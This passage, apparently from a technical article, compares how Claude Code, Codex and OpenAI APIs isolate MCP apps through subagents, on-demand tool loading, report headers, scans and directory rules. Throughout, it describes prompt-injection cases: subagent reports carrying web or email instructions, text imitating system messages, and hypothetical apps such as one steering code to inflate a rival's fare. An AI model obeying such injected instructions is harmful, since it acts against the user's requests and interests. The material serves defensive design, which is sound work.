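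App developers can't easily limit an MCP server to one subagent for their users. For security reasons, Claude Code ignores server definitions in subagents that come with a plugin. A developer can include the server in the plugin itself, but it is then available throughout the session. To limit it to the subagent, a user has to copy the subagent's file into their own settings, which few people are likely to do.

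OpenAI's products vary in the same way. OpenAI's *Subagents* shows how to define custom agents in Codex, the company's coding agent, with their own instructions and MCP servers. One example agent checks technical documentation through a server listed only in its own file. An agent without a server list inherits its parent's servers. Codex layers each agent's file on top of the existing settings, so listing one server may not remove the inherited ones, and a developer should check whether it does.

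OpenAI also offers subagents through two APIs. In the Responses API, each subagent has its own context, but every agent gets all the tools in the request. In the Agents API, according to OpenAI, subagents inherit the configured MCP tools and the credentials for using them, and they share one file system.

| Product | What a subagent starts with | Apps it can use by default | Can one app be limited to one subagent? |
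|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, ordinary subagent | A task message, its own instructions and usually the project's | Those of the main conversation | Yes, if the user defines the server there |
| Claude Code, fork | The whole conversation | Those of the main conversation | No |
| Codex, custom agent | A task and its own instructions | Those of the parent agent | Yes, through the agent's file |
| OpenAI Responses API | A task in its own context | All those in the request | No |
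| OpenAI Agents API | A task in its own context | All configured MCP servers | OpenAI describes no such setting |

These are tools for programmers. For ordinary ChatGPT, the best evidence is still Wang and colleagues' tests from May 2026, in which a message from one app changed what the model did with another app.

### What a short report leaves out

Giving each app its own subagent can itself cause mistakes. Suppose a user in London asks for a return flight from Tokyo and wants it in the calendar. The flight subagent reports a suitable flight that leaves at 10:30. The flight app's instruction to use the airport's local time stays in that subagent's context, so the main model may have no indication that 10:30 is Tokyo time. It passes "10:30" to the calendar subagent, which is instructed to use the user's home time zone, and the calendar shows the flight at 10:30 London time.

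In a shared context, a careful model could have converted the time because it would have had the flight app's instruction and the original list of flights. With separate contexts, the main model has to request the time zone when it delegates the search, or query the subagent afterwards. Claude Code lets most subagents resume with their full history, so a follow-up query works, but it takes another model call.

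OpenAI says separate contexts reduce interference between unrelated lines of work and improve performance, but it gives no measurements. It also warns that subagents can increase token use, and advises against them when each step depends directly on the one before. Many of the requests that make it useful to combine apps have dependent steps like these, such as finding a flight and then adding it to a calendar.

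### Labels on what comes back

A subagent may read web pages or emails that the user has never seen, and its report can carry instructions from them into the main conversation. Wang and colleagues expect even ideal isolation to have this weakness. Claude Code tries to reduce it in two ways.

First, Claude Code puts a header on each report that a subagent returns. The header states that any instructions or claims of approval inside are the subagent's own words and carry no authority from the user. Second, a program scans the report for text that imitates Claude Code's own messages. It inserts a backslash so that the imitation reads as ordinary text, and sometimes adds a warning line. It also adds the warning if the report mentions settings that switch off permission checks.

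Anthropic says the scan never removes text or judges whether it is malicious. For example, a hotel app might add a note that the user prefers Osaka for all future searches. The note doesn't imitate a system message or mention a permission setting, so it would pass the scan unchanged, and the main model would have to decide how to treat it.

The header should help somewhat, but Anthropic's documentation gives no figures. A header stating explicitly that an app's report lacks the user's authority may work better than a neutral source label, which seems to have little effect. When two benign apps conflict, though, the header gives the model no basis for choosing between them, because neither app's report carries the user's authority.

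Claude Code has another check in its auto mode, where a classifier approves or blocks actions in place of the user. The classifier also reviews a subagent's work and final report before the main model receives the report. This could catch attacks that the simple scan misses, although the classifier has to read the untrusted text too.

Permissions can be shared even when contexts are separate. If a background subagent asks for approval and the user grants it for the rest of the session, Claude Code also applies that approval to the main conversation. IsolateGPT instead ties permission for an exchange to the two spokes involved.

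### Loading tools only when needed

On-demand loading shortens the context by leaving out full tool descriptions until the model searches for them. In Anthropic's test with more than 50 MCP tools, loading everything before work began used about 77,000 tokens, compared with about 8,700 when the model searched for three to five relevant tools. Anthropic calls this an 85% reduction, though these totals give 89%.

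In Anthropic's internal tests with large sets of tools, Opus 4's accuracy rose from 49% to 74%, and Opus 4.5's from 79.5% to 88.1%. Opus 4.5 gained less, but its error rate still fell by about 40%. Both models are now old, so the benefit may be different for current ones.

OpenAI tested GPT-5.4 on 250 tasks from the MCP Atlas benchmark, with all 36 servers enabled. *GPT-5.4 Computer Use and Tool Search in Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that tool search cut token use by 47% with no loss of accuracy. A post on OpenAI's forum, *GPT-5.4 deep dive*, describes this as a reduction in total tokens. Anthropic's percentage covers only the context before work begins, so the two figures don't show whose system saves more.

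Neither company measured interference. Opus 4 may have improved because fewer irrelevant instructions affected its choices, or just because a shorter list was easier to search. To separate these explanations, a tester could load one unneeded app with an overbroad instruction, then swap in an equally long app with narrow instructions and compare the results.

On-demand loading also doesn't keep everything out of the context. According to OpenAI, if a developer using the Responses API defers a single function that belongs to no server or other group, the function's name and description are still in the model's context from the start, and loading it mainly adds the list of arguments. An instruction in that description can therefore affect the model before the function is loaded.

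Loaded tools also stay in the context, so Creative Muse's instruction can still be there long after the user's request for a story. A developer can remove a loaded tool, but the system must then reprocess everything after it instead of reusing its earlier work, which is slower and more expensive.

The search adds a step that can fail. If the model doesn't find Symptom Solver, it may answer the medical question without the app. A complete list would use more of the context but make the app available.

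OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* describes another way to keep material out of the context. In programmatic tool calling, code runs several tool calls, combines the results and returns only the relevant part. With the two ride-sharing apps, the code could compare the fares as numbers, so the model wouldn't need to read either app's full output. ACE works similarly, but its planner writes the program before reading any app's description. In OpenAI's system, the model can have both apps' descriptions in its context when it writes the code, so Quick Ride's instruction could lead it to write code that adds $10 to Metro Hail's fare.

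### Rules for apps in the directories

Both companies also try to keep conflicting instructions out of their directories. Anthropic's current policy requires narrow, unambiguous tool descriptions. An app must not interfere with Claude's calls to other tools or push Claude to call other software the user didn't request. Its descriptions "must not create confusion or conflict" with other software in the directory. An earlier version of the policy used "should not" for all three prohibitions.

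OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* forbid descriptions that are manipulative or overbroad, or that favour or disparage other services. They also forbid a tool from directing the model to call another plugin to finish the tool's job.

Both OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules cover Quick Ride's attempt to raise a rival's fare and Creative Muse's claim to every query. Travel Mate's request for any personal information already recorded conflicts with both companies' requirement that apps collect only the data they need. OpenAI also bans plugins from collecting protected health information, which would probably exclude Health Companion too.

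OpenAI's guidelines don't clearly prohibit the calendar app's time zone rule. Anthropic's ban on conflict seems to cover it, because the ban applies even without bad intent, but a reviewer would still have to check the calendar app alongside the flight app.

Anthropic also advises developers to describe what a tool does and not tell Claude how to behave. Following this advice strictly would prevent many accidental conflicts, but it would also remove useful guidance, such as an instruction to check a project's status before changing it. The stated ground for rejection is narrower and covers instructions about behaviour unrelated to the tool's function.

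### What is known about enforcement

When a developer submits an MCP server, Anthropic scans it automatically and by default lists it as a Community connector. Listings that an automated assessment flags as highly useful may then get a slower Verified review, in which reviewers test each tool. All connectors must meet the same criteria, but many will have passed only the scan.

Anthropic says it also conducts ongoing reviews, which could catch a developer who changes a description after approval. OpenAI says it scans skills automatically and may remove approved plugins that later break its rules. Neither company's published rules include the number of apps it has rejected or removed for steering the model, so it is hard to tell how much effect the rules have beyond discouraging careful developers.

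Review also affects which actions need the user's approval. Both companies require developers to label tools that only read data and tools that can delete or overwrite it. In Claude, tools labeled read-only can run without approval each time, while tools labeled destructive always need it. A wrong label could therefore let a misdirected call run without approval. OpenAI checks for wrong labels in its automated review, and warns in its guidelines that labels don't replace human confirmation of irreversible actions.

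Directory rules don't cover apps that people add from elsewhere. Companies can connect their own MCP apps to ChatGPT through Developer Mode, and OpenAI tells administrators who use it to watch for prompt injection and malicious servers. Administrators can see which apps their company has connected, so they could test the apps together before employees use them.

### The measures compared

The table assumes that each measure works as intended. They can be combined, for example by loading tools on demand inside a subagent.

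| Measure | Instructions that remain together | Conflicts it prevents | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subagents with one app each | The main model's instructions and the subagents' descriptions; each app's instructions stay in its own subagent | Most direct conflicts of style, scope and procedure between apps, but not delegation to the wrong subagent or instructions in a report | Loses details that the task message or report omits; needs extra model calls |
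| Subagents that inherit all apps | Those of every inherited app | Some effects of earlier conversation and long outputs, unless the subagent is a fork | The same as above |
| On-demand loading | Those of every loaded app, plus short descriptions of the rest | Most interference from apps that the task doesn't need | Needs a search step; may miss a useful app |
| Name prefixes | All | Calls that reach the wrong server because two tools share a name, if the client uses the full name | A few tokens; no extra calls |
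| Store rules | Those of all connected apps that pass review | Manipulative or overbroad descriptions that a scan or reviewer recognises | No extra calls during use; may exclude useful guidance |
| Source labels | All | Some cases in which the model mistakes an app's or subagent's text for the user's instructions | A few tokens; no extra calls |
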